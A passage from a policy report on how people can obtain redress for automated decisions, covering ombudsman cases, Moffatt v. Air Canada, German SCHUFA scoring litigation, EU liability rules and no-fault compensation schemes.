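### Volumes and waiting times

The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,872 new cases in 2025/26, down from 305,918 the year before, and resolved 224,261. Each resolved case cost £1,175. The service found for the consumer in 30% of complaints, down from 34% a year earlier (*Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*). It publishes these figures by product, such as credit cards or current accounts, so they do not show how many complaints concerned automated decisions or what their outcomes were.

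The uphold rate also depends on which cases the service closes. Between April and June 2026 it was 26%, or 30% excluding complaints about commission on car loans, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026). Staff closed some of the weaker car-loan cases that quarter, while many others had to wait for legal challenges.

In the same quarter, the service closed 51% of cases within three months. It counts that time from the start of its investigation, after the bank has had its eight weeks. A customer whose bank uses all eight weeks can therefore wait about five months from her first complaint and still be counted in the 51%. Across 2025/26, the service closed 77% of cases within six months, excluding car-loan complaints.

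At the end of March 2026, 157,990 cases were waiting. Staff could not move 92,956 of them forward, mostly because legal questions about car loans were unresolved. The other 65,034 were a tolerable queue, about three and a half months' work at the past year's pace.

But demand is rising again. The service received 110,500 complaints between April and September 2026 (Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026)) and expects 273,100 in 2027/28 (Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026)).

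### A blocked payment of £5.50

The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its final decisions, which show how an ombudsman deals with an automated system. *DRN-5785219*, from 2025, concerns a man identified as Mr A, whose card payment of around £5 had gone through every month for many months. One month the amount was around £5.50, and Halifax's automated fraud system flagged the payment and restricted his account. The bank texted him to ask whether the payment was genuine. Mr A has a disability that makes such matters difficult for him, and he worried that the text was a scam. He eventually confirmed the payment, and Halifax lifted the restriction.

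Halifax told Mr A it had done nothing wrong, and the investigator agreed. Mr A asked for an ombudsman, who reversed the investigator's view and ordered Halifax to pay £100.

The ombudsman learned little about the software. Halifax indicated only that the larger change in the amount "may have been a contributing factor". In the decision, the ombudsman mentioned no score, threshold or rule, and gave no figure for how many other customers the system had stopped for the same reason. The staff who answered the complaint may not have known any of this themselves.

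The ombudsman could still decide the case because he judged the result without examining the model. Halifax had supplied a list, labelled "a" to "o", of the situations in which its terms allowed it to block a payment, and he found that none applied. The payment's history also made an extra 50p look harmless. He accepted that banks must run fraud systems and that setting them well is hard, but concluded that this one was clearly over-zealous.

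An ombudsman can therefore correct an automated decision without examining how the system works, provided that the decision looks unreasonable from the outside. The remedy was correspondingly limited to Mr A's case. Halifax had to pay him, but the ombudsman did not require it to adjust the system, so another customer whose subscription rises by 50p would have to begin with their own complaint to the bank.

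### Wrong decisions that count as fair

The same approach can leave a wrong decision standing. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6048841*, the systems of the online bank Kroo flagged a customer's payment as suspicious, and the bank restricted his whole account. The suspicion was wrong, but the ombudsman rejected the complaint because the bank had genuinely held it and the bank's terms therefore allowed the restriction. The ombudsman was deciding whether the bank had behaved fairly given what it knew at the time.

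That standard is defensible for fraud checks, since a bank that had to pay for every false alarm would let more fraud through. It is another reason not to treat the 30% uphold rate as an error rate.

An ombudsman can sometimes see evidence that the customer cannot. In June 2025 Santander's fraud system stopped a man's £10,000 payment to a property investment firm, and the bank restricted his online banking until 1 July. He wanted to know which markers or thresholds had triggered the block. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5750606*, the ombudsman says he listened to the recorded calls and looked at the bank's script of questions and its checks on the firm, but tells the man he cannot divulge the checks. The ombudsman found that Santander had acted fairly, but the man could not examine the central evidence for that finding himself.

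Credit refusals are harder for an ombudsman to judge than blocked payments, because lenders may set their own criteria and keep them confidential. Bank of Scotland told one applicant only that its system had declined him. In a provisional decision, the ombudsman wrote that the rules did not let him make the bank reveal specific details of its lending criteria, and that he could only invite it to look at the application again and say more if it could (Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5242765*). Another ombudsman, considering a refusal by M&S, wrote that the service cannot tell a firm to overturn a lending decision (Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4734490*).

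The woman with the false debt on her record would probably do better than these applicants if she lived in Britain. She could complain about both the lender and the credit agency, and an ombudsman could see that the debt belonged to somebody with a different date of birth without access to the scoring model. She could expect a corrected file and some compensation, but perhaps not the loan. An applicant whom the model had scored badly on accurate data would have a much weaker complaint. The ombudsman could check that a lender had applied its criteria consistently or had carried out a proper manual review, as Tesco Bank did in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5176975*, but would not judge whether the criteria were good.

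One refused applicant complained that banks were lending through "bots" that were not fit for purpose. The ombudsman rejected the complaint because the bank had applied its own criteria. The applicant then complained to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the banks, that it was allowing a systemic problem. The FCA treated this as an objection to its rules, which its complaints scheme does not cover, according to the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *202400399* (2024). The ombudsman could consider only the individual refusal, and the FCA did not have to answer a complaint about the system.

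### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The fee for professional representatives was the first of several changes meant to make the service quicker and its decisions more predictable. Since 1 October 2026, the service has also been able to dismiss complaints that involve no financial loss and no material distress or inconvenience (Professional Adviser, *FOS reveals next phase of reforms*, 2026). Before then, it used its dismissal powers sparingly, on just over 1,000 of more than 225,000 complaints in 2024/25.

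Mr A had lost no money, so under the new rule his complaint would depend on his distress, which his disability made easier to show. The ombudsman might not hear a complaint over the same £5.50 from a customer without a disability. That customer's loss would be trivial, but many small complaints may be the only outside sign that a fraud system is too strict, and the ombudsman would have a reason to turn them away.

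The service also plans a registration stage, in which staff will check that a complaint is ready to investigate before passing it to an investigator. Missing information currently delays the first assessment by more than three weeks on average. But the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) reports that about a quarter of people in a YouGov survey said earlier requests for information could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. People contesting an automated decision are especially likely to lack this information because the firm holds it. The service says it will ask for the same information as before, only sooner, and planned to start testing this on fraud and scam cases in October 2026.

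A bill that the government introduced in May 2026 contains the most far-reaching change. It would require the ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly if the firm had met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, as those rules were intended to apply. Firms like the certainty, but consumer groups worry that the ombudsman would no longer consider good industry practice separately. The service has kept good industry practice in its test while Parliament debates the bill.

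How much this matters for automated decisions depends on how detailed the FCA's rules are. The ombudsman in the Santander case pointed out that the rules on fraud prevention let banks choose their own measures. A bank can fairly easily argue that it has complied with rules like that. The decision in Mr A's case identified no breach of an FCA rule, so under the bill an ombudsman might find it harder to rule for someone like him.

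### How one complaint becomes a systemic finding

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) does much the same job as the British service, but it must also identify systemic issues that arise from complaints, refer them to the firm and report them to the regulators. This requirement comes from the regulator's guide to overseeing AFCA, according to AFCA's *Systemic issues insights report*.

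Suppose the woman with the false debt lived in Australia. The staff member handling her complaint at the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) notices that the debt collector's software matched her to the debtor by surname and postcode alone. That is enough to settle her case, but it also suggests that the software has mismatched other people. AFCA opens a separate investigation and asks the collector how the matching works and how many files it has affected. If the answers confirm the fault, AFCA reports it to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the main financial regulator. The collector then has to find the other people, correct their records and refund any losses, while AFCA monitors its progress.

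ASIC can take the collector to court or restrict its licence. AFCA has no such powers and concentrates on compensating people and fixing the process that caused the complaints. AFCA also depends on the collector's own records to find the people affected, so if the collector kept poor records of its matches, some of those people might not be found.

The sums secured through AFCA's systemic investigations vary widely. In one year AFCA referred 225 systemic investigations to firms, and 159,051 consumers received A$44.7 million (AFCA's *Annual Review*). In the second half of 2024–25 it carried out 86 investigations, reported 50 matters to regulators and secured A$3.4 million, according to Insurance Business' *AFCA report reveals systemic issues in Australian insurance sector*. Some remedies are not monetary, such as corrected credit reports or reinstated insurance.

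From its opening in 2018 to 2025, AFCA handled around 570,000 complaints, and its systemic work returned A$392 million to 5.4 million people (Broker News' *AFCA complaints top 100,000 as advice and insurance issues grow*). That is more than nine people repaid for every complaint, with an average of about A$73 each. Hardly anyone would go to an ombudsman over A$73, so most of these people would presumably have got nothing from a scheme that dealt only with individual complaints.

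Few complaints lead to such an investigation. Wood reports in *AFCA complaints hit record high in 2025* that AFCA received 111,373 complaints that year. At a rate of 86 investigations in six months, there is roughly one investigation for every 650 complaints. Most complaints probably concern a problem particular to one customer, but nobody outside AFCA can tell how many shared faults its staff overlook.

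The figures also cover every kind of fault, from misleading documents to miscalculated interest. The themes AFCA identified in the first half of 2025–26 did include failures of automation and of moves between computer systems, according to Bright Law's *AFCA releases latest systemic issues insights*.

In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service shares what it learns with the FCA, but the FCA and the firms are mainly responsible for repaying customers who have not complained. The 2026 bill would require the ombudsman to ask for the FCA's view whenever an issue might have wider implications for consumers, and would give the FCA new tools for compensating large groups.

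### Ombudsmen for public bodies

Someone who loses a benefit because of a government computer system usually has to go to a different kind of ombudsman, whose findings are mostly recommendations. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has made non-binding suggestions to the European Commission on keeping its use of AI in decision-making accountable (European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission’s use of AI*).

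Governments often follow an ombudsman's recommendations, because refusing is embarrassing. They are more likely to refuse when the bill is large. In December 2024 the British government accepted its parliamentary ombudsman's finding that it had been slow to write to women about a rise in their pension age, but refused to pay the compensation the ombudsman had recommended. A mistake in a benefits system can affect hundreds of thousands of people, so a ministry has most reason to resist a recommendation when it would do the most good. In Australia, the automated welfare-debt scheme Robodebt kept running for more than two years after an ombudsman's report on it.

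There is little research on how well ombudsmen handle automated decisions. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) analyses documents from the British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen that review public decisions. It finds that reviewers cannot see how the system reached its result, that the law is unclear about which rules apply and who is responsible, and that reviewers lack technical expertise. Alshehri's proposed remedies include training and a stronger expert body to support reviewers.

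The published financial decisions fit the first and third of these findings. None of the decisions described above mentions a technical examination of the software. But the thesis can't show how often the obstacles lead to a wrong result, and Mr A's case shows that a reviewer can sometimes do without the technical evidence.

### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Several people and organisations have proposed a separate ombudsman for AI. *AI's Redress Problem* (Ogunleye, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, called for an independent arbiter of complaints who would also keep a public record of AI incidents. Regulators could then look for trends, and developers could learn from one another's mistakes (Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, recommended an AI ombudsman similar to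 the financial ombudsman (Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues*).

In its *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper*, the Australian consumer group CHOICE supported a digital ombudsman alongside an AI commissioner with regulatory powers. In March 2026 Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament, proposed a commissioner who would hear complaints about AI decisions, analyse algorithmic errors and help settle disputes before they reach court, according to www1.ru (2026).

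The main attraction of a single AI ombudsman is expertise. Bank customers, benefit claimants and job applicants may all face the same kinds of software, and one office could employ people who know how to test it. By seeing complaints about the same supplier from several industries, it might also spot a fault that looks like an isolated case to each industry's own ombudsman. But specialists need access to the system as well as the skill to examine it. If a lender could still keep its criteria confidential, an AI ombudsman would be in much the same position as the ombudsman who could only invite Bank of Scotland to say more.

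A more serious objection is that an AI ombudsman would overlap with existing bodies. A British applicant who is wrongly refused credit can already complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about the bank and to the data protection authority about her data. A third office would have to agree with both on who takes which case, and an applicant might spend months finding the right one. Firms could also dispute whether a decision involved AI, much as they argue about human involvement under Article 22. An AI ombudsman would still need to understand lending to judge a loan refusal.

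For financial complaints, it would probably be better to give the existing ombudsmen access to shared technical staff than to create a new office. The case for a new office is stronger where no ombudsman exists. Britain, for example, has no ombudsman for job applicants rejected by an employer's software.

A new scheme would also have to cope with surges in complaints, since one faulty update can affect every customer of a large company on the same day. The car-loan dispute brought an established service 73,328 complaints in 2024/25 alone, and most of the cases stuck in March 2026 came from it. A new office with a small staff would fall behind much faster unless, like AFCA, it could investigate the shared fault once and have the firm repay everyone affected.

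Critics worry that an ombudsman funded by an industry will go easy on it. A compulsory levy and a fee that is the same whoever wins reduce that risk, since an unhappy bank can't withdraw its share. Companies still have a say in the size of the budget, which the British service consults on every year. In November 2025 the service proposed raising the levy from £70 million to £86 million (Kenning (2025), in *FOS plans to hike levies to £86m*), and it confirmed an increase the following April (Kenning (2026), in *FOS trims forecast for insurance cases*).

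A financial services ombudsman can bill firms from a list of licence holders, but no such list exists for everyone who uses AI to make decisions. An AI ombudsman would have to charge the employer or lender that made the decision, the company that supplied the software, or the taxpayer. If it charged a small employer £650 for each complaint from a rejected applicant, the employer might stop using the software or stop telling applicants about it.

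## Small-claims courts and online tribunals

People whose complaints no ombudsman covers can still sue, usually in a small-claims court if the sum is small. These courts have simpler rules and lower fees than ordinary courts, most people use them without a lawyer, and their judgments bind the loser. But claimants have to prove their cases themselves.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight there from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. A chatbot on the site told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its message linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

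Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that hears small claims up to C$5,000. Neither side used an outside lawyer.

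In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. He found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care. The chatbot's statement was misleading, as the airline's own web page showed. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Relying on it cost Moffatt money, since Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

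Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The well-known phrase about the chatbot being a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of what this argument implied. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them and gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the airline had withheld the evidence because it would not have helped its case. He accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way before taxes and charges. On 14 February 2024, 15 months after the chatbot's reply, he ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

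The chatbot gave Moffatt wrong information but did not decide whether Moffatt was eligible for anything, so the case is only indirectly relevant to someone refused a loan by software. Moffatt's claim was also much easier to prove. The screenshot preserved the chatbot's statement, the airline's website contained the correct answer, and the loss was the difference between two fares. Nobody needed to know how the chatbot worked. A letter that reads "Your application has been declined" is accurate even if the lender should have accepted the application, so the applicant cannot prove the mistake by showing that the letter is false.

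### Two years for a decision

The tribunal's process starts with the Solution Explorer, a free online questionnaire that provides legal information and template letters. People used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), and only a quarter of those sessions led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved the problem themselves, though some presumably gave up.

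If someone files a claim, the two sides first try to negotiate on a private web page. A case manager then helps them look for a settlement, which the tribunal can turn into an enforceable order. If they don't settle, a tribunal member decides the case, usually on the documents alone.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Fees* page lists charges of C$75 to file a claim of up to C$3,000 online, or C$125 for a larger one, plus C$50 for a decision. People on low incomes can ask for a waiver, and the loser generally refunds the winner's fees. In 2024/25, fees covered about 4% of the tribunal's costs, which came to C$2,109 per dispute closed, more than two and a half times Moffatt's award.

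The tribunal used to handle small claims quickly, but it has slowed down. *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022), by HiiL, a Dutch organisation that studies justice systems, reported a median of 57 days for a small claim. By 2024/25 the median was 198 days and the average was 250. New disputes of all kinds had risen by 66% in three years, and the tribunal's funding had not kept up.

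The 198-day figure understates the wait in a contested case because it includes claims that people withdrew or that nobody defended. Shelley Lopez, the tribunal's chair, writes in *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do* that a typical small claim can now take about two years to reach a final decision. That includes about six months of waiting for a tribunal member after both sides have submitted everything.

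In one month of 2026 the Civil Resolution Tribunal received 635 small claims and closed 548. That left 6,735 open, which would take about a year to close at that pace. Of the 548, claimants withdrew 232 and the two sides formally settled 22. Many people withdraw because they have reached an agreement, so the total number of settlements is between 22 and 254. Tribunal members made final decisions in 104 cases.

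Another 190 cases ended in default or non-compliance decisions, mostly because the respondent never answered. The tribunal generally assumes that such a respondent is liable, and a court can enforce the tribunal's order. A default decision from the tribunal is therefore worth far more than one from a dispute settlement body.

Ordinary small-claims courts can be slow too. In England and Wales, small claims that reached trial between April and June 2026 had taken a median of 41 weeks, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The county courts issued 368,000 judgments in those three months, 94% of them by default. The Ministry of Justice thinks claims for parking charges on private land probably drove the record number of new cases. Parking companies commonly use cameras that read number plates, so a driver wrongly charged by such a system may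 be the defendant rather than the claimant, and may lose by default by not responding to the claim.

### Breach, causation and loss

If the woman with the false debt on her record sues over her refused loan, she has to show that the lender or the database provider broke a legal duty, that the breach caused the refusal, and that the refusal harmed her.

A lender has no general duty to lend, so a poor decision is not in itself a breach. If the lender relied on a wrong record of an applicant's debt, her best argument is that the GDPR requires accurate data, and the debt contract would prove the error. An applicant whose data is accurate has a much harder task. To show that the model gives too much weight to his postcode, he needs to know what weight it gives. To show discrimination, he needs to know how the lender treated similar applicants from other backgrounds.

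Even the woman's claim can fail on causation. Suppose the lender accepts applicants with at least 600 points and she scored 560 (invented figures). If the false debt lowered her score by 60 points, she would otherwise have had 620 and received the loan. But if it lowered her score by only 25, the lender would have refused her anyway, at 585. She would get the same refusal letter in both cases, and she can't recalculate the score herself.

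Her loss also depends on the lender's records. If she then borrowed €6,000 elsewhere for three years at 12%, when the first lender would have charged 7%, she paid about €505 more in interest. But a lender that sets its rates by score might have charged her 10%, which would reduce the loss to about €205.

Moffatt's evidence about the reduced fare had a similar gap, which the tribunal filled by drawing an adverse inference against the airline. A judge might draw the same inference against a lender that would not produce its calculations. But Moffatt had a figure from a phone call for the airline to rebut, while an applicant who doesn't know her score has no figure to offer.

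### Testing the model before suing

Stewart found that challengers rarely win without evidence, and describes two gates that a case has to pass. The first is access to evidence and the second is whether the law recognises the claim. Outside disputes with platforms, challengers with private lawyers won all 17 completed cases in which they had evidence, but only 1 of 8 in which they had none. Lack of evidence may also slow cases down. Of the 28 cases without it, 17 were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the other 140.

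The evidence for the second gate is weaker. Stewart's examples are six failed American lawsuits against online platforms. He attributes the defeats to Section 230, a statute that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. He also records the plaintiffs as having had full access to evidence about the algorithms, which is doubtful because courts dismissed the cases before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents.

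Part of the link between evidence and success also comes from the way Stewart sorted the cases. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that are more likely to win anyway. The collection is a poor guide to small disputes, because a settlement counted as a success only if it was worth at least $50,000.

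Stewart's proposed remedy would still be useful to someone with a small claim. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, she could request access to the version of the model that decided her case and submit up to 50 altered applications to it. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer then has to justify the difference.

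The woman with the false debt could find out whether the error caused her refusal by running a single test, using the same application without the debt. A company could rig the test version, as carmakers rigged emissions tests, so the proposal includes unannounced audits by regulators.

### Damages under the GDPR

A German court has already ordered something similar to Stewart's test. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of around €3,000, and all of them refused. The regional court ordered the credit agency SCHUFA to state, for each piece of data it had used, what her score would have been without it.

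The court also anticipated a problem with removing one item at a time. If either of two late payments is enough to ruin a score, leaving out one changes nothing. In such cases, SCHUFA therefore has to group similar items and give the score that results when it leaves out the whole group.

The court also awarded her €3,000 under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial damage. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between the two. It also ruled that national courts may not reject a claim because the damage is not serious enough. The company must prove that it was not at fault. Because damages are meant to compensate rather than punish, a company that broke the law deliberately does not owe more for the same harm.

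Awards are usually small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice counts loss of control over personal data as damage in itself, and reaffirmed this in November 2025 after data from a music streaming service appeared on the darknet (Clyde & Co, *GDPR damages after darknet publication*, 2026). In an earlier case about a Facebook leak, it had suggested damages of about €100. In another case, a woman sought up to €6,000 after a company wrongly reported her to the credit bureau SCHUFA. An appeal court awarded her €500, which the Federal Court confirmed while indicating that even this might be too much (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

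Courts have awarded compensation for breaches of Article 22 in several cases. The Bayreuth court that awarded the €3,000 also found that SCHUFA had explained the scores inadequately. A court in Bamberg awarded €1,000 in March 2025. A court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

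It is unclear whether these awards will stand. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal against the Bamberg and Bayreuth judgments, and higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg have rejected similar claims, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* explains. The courts disagree about who has to prove that the bank relied on the score.

The Bayreuth court presumed that banks rely heavily on a score they pay for, at least for small loans, and left it to SCHUFA to show otherwise. The woman still had to identify specific refusals, which she did by going through the list of banks' enquiries with the judge. The higher courts object that the EU's Court of Justice created no such presumption, and that German law requires lenders to consider other factors, such as income. In July 2025 OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025)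 again rejected a claim because the claimant had not shown that any decision rested largely on the score.

The Bayreuth approach seems fairer, because SCHUFA has contracts with the banks and can ask them how they decided, while many applicants have only an unexplained refusal. If a bank did weigh the applicant's savings and job history, SCHUFA can win by proving it.

The woman in Bayreuth may have lost money by suing. The court rejected most of her other requests, such as a general ban on automated scoring, and ordered her to pay three quarters of the costs. For a dispute valued at €16,000, the statutory fees for the court and two lawyers come to nearly €5,000. Her share was probably more than the €3,000 she won, though she may have had legal insurance to cover it. Suing for the money alone would have been much cheaper, but would not have got her the list of scores.

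### The European Small Claims Procedure

A claimant can use the European Small Claims Procedure to claim up to €5,000 from a company in another EU country. The European Commission's *Consumer Redress Landscape* sets out the steps. She fills in a standard form, attaches her evidence and sends it to the competent court. The court forwards the claim to the company within 14 days, the company has 30 days to respond, and the court then has 30 days to give judgment or ask for more details. These periods add up to 74 days if the court needs nothing further. She needs no lawyer, and any hearing is usually by video. The judgment is enforceable in every EU country except Denmark, which does not take part.

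A passenger misled by a foreign airline's chatbot could use the European Small Claims Procedure, but the procedure fits few automated decisions. Its regulation excludes social security and employment law, so people cannot use it for a wrongly stopped benefit. The regulation also excludes violations of privacy, and a lender could argue that this exclusion covers a GDPR claim.

The procedure had few users in its early years. A European Commission review found that the number of applications in 2012 ranged from 3 in Bulgaria to 1,047 in Spain. Claims were then limited to €2,000, and the increase to €5,000 in 2017 may have attracted more people.

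### Defective software

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

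The rules on evidence would be very helpful to someone challenging a credit score. A claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

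But the directive does not cover a refused loan. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. A patient could claim if faulty triage software sent him home and his appendix burst. Someone might also have a claim if a storage service's defective software destroyed their family photos, but the potter probably could not claim for pictures of her stock. The directive excludes the woman's €505 in extra interest.

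The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have covered more of these losses. It would have applied to any damage that national law compensates, which in some countries includes purely financial loss. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach influenced the system's output.

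The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, opposed the withdrawal, and supporters warned that claimants would have to rely on 27 sets of national rules. Consumer groups had criticised the proposal as too weak because people would still have had to prove fault.

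The presumption would have only partly helped the woman with the false debt. It would have linked careless data matching to her low score, but she would still have had to prove that the score led to the refusal. Claimants in Munich and Nuremberg have failed at this step. The right to disclosure would have helped her more, because the lender's records could show whether she would have passed without the debt.

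### When people should sue together

Many claimants with the same problem can share the cost of proving it. If F is the cost of proving the fault, c the additional cost for each person, L each person's loss and p the chance of winning, a joint claim by n people is worthwhile when

n(pL − c) > F

In the opening example, pL was €240. If examining the software costs €60,000 and handling each additional claim costs €40, the group needs more than 300 people for the case to be worth bringing. A single claimant would have to spend €60,000 to pursue €240.

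Under the EU's rules on representative actions, an approved consumer organisation or public body can go to court on behalf of everyone harmed by the same unlawful practice. As the European Commission explains, the organisation or body can ask the court to stop the practice, order compensation, or both. The rules cover breaches of the GDPR.

Grouping claims works best when the same evidence proves everyone's case and each person's loss is easy to calculate. If a lender's software charged the wrong interest rate on 20,000 loans, the lender's records would show who had overpaid and by how much. Someone like Moffatt, with a screenshot and a receipt, can do better by claiming alone.

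Refusals based on a score are harder to group because a shared fault may have changed the outcome for only some applicants. If a court could order the lender to rescore every affected application without the false data, it would not need to hear each applicant to find out whose outcome the fault had changed.

The law of damages can also determine whether a joint claim is possible. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users over alleged tracking, because each user would have had to prove individual damage. Germany treats loss of control over data as damage in itself, which removes much of that obstacle for data leaks. At €100 each, 20,000 people would receive €2 million in total, easily enough to pay for an expert. However, €100 would cover only a fifth of the woman's extra interest.

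## No-fault funds and government compensation schemes

A no-fault fund pays people for a defined kind of harm without requiring the proof of blame that a court usually would. In return, payments are limited, and claimants often give up some or all of their right to sue. The organisations that pay into the fund can predict their costs more easily.

Whoever designs such a fund has to make five choices:

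- Covered harm: which injuries or losses qualify.
- Causation test: what has to connect the harm to its supposed cause, and who has to show it.
- Payment schedule: how much each kind of harm is worth.
- Funding: who pays in, and on what basis.
- Right to sue: whether claimants can still go to court.

### Vaccine injuries in the United States

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 to limit vaccine makers' liability and give people injured by routine vaccines an easier way to get compensation. A petitioner files a claim against the federal health department in the US Court of Federal Claims, where specialist judges known as special masters decide it.

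The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes two ways for a petitioner to establish that a vaccine caused her injury. The Vaccine Injury Table covers sixteen types of vaccine and lists specific injuries for them, along with the period in which each injury must begin. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, that period is four hours. If her injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. If it doesn't, she must present a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval between the vaccination and the injury. In either case, she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

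The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, but the 1986 Act capped payment for pain and suffering at $250,000. Manufacturers fund it through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A petitioner cannot sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000 until she has gone through the programme, and even then the law limits what she can sue for.

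Congress wanted petitions decided quickly. It first gave the special masters 365 days to decide each one, then shortened the limit to 240 days in 1989. But a decision takes two to three years on average, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that reviews the medical evidence. Decisions used to take longer: a 2014 government study found an average of five and a half years for petitions filed since 1999, or about three and a half excluding the many claims that vaccines had caused autism.

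The law allows only eight special masters. At the start of August 2026, about 3,400 petitions were pending, which would take more than two and a half years to resolve at the 2025 pace.

If the special master misses the 240-day deadline, which was meant to speed up the fund, the petitioner can withdraw and sue the manufacturer instead. The Congressional Research Service reports that one lawyer started and then withdrew about 320 cases so that clients could sue Merck over its Gardasil vaccine.

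Since 1988 the programme has compensated 13,310 of the 26,670 petitions it has decided, or about half. It dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, many of them presumably about autism. The share compensated is now much higher, at 80% in the 2025 fiscal year and 84% in the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year.

The programme makes most of these payments without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Between June 2024 and November 2025 it compensated 1,452 petitioners, but the health department had conceded only 592 of those cases (Pearlman, 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). The two sides settled most of the others. Settlement lets the programme pay people without resolving a medical question that might take years, but some of the money goes to people whose injuries had another cause.

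Petitioners still need lawyers even though they do not have to prove fault. The programme usually pays their lawyers whether they win or lose. In the 2025 fiscal year it paid $63.8 million in lawyers' fees and costs and $142.9 million in awards, so legal costs made up about 31% of the total.

A fund's causation test matters more than its no-fault label. The United States has a separate fund for injuries from emergency medical products, including many Covid-19 vaccines. It also pays without proof of blame, but it requires much stronger medical evidence. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

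### Accidents in New Zealand

New Zealand applies the no-fault principle to almost every accidental injury. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), runs the scheme, which goes back to a 1967 royal commission chaired by the judge Owen Woodhouse, according to ACC's *Service Agreement 2025 2026*. The scheme covers people hurt at home, at work, on the road or by medical treatment. In exchange, they generally cannot sue for compensation for a covered injury.

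In New Zealand, someone who falls off a ladder and breaks her wrist goes to a doctor, who treats her and files a claim with the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC). She does not have to show that the ladder was defective, and she is covered even if the fall was her own fault. If she can't work, ACC pays her 80% of her usual earnings after the first week. Levies on employers, earners and vehicle owners fund the scheme, and the government pays for people without earnings.

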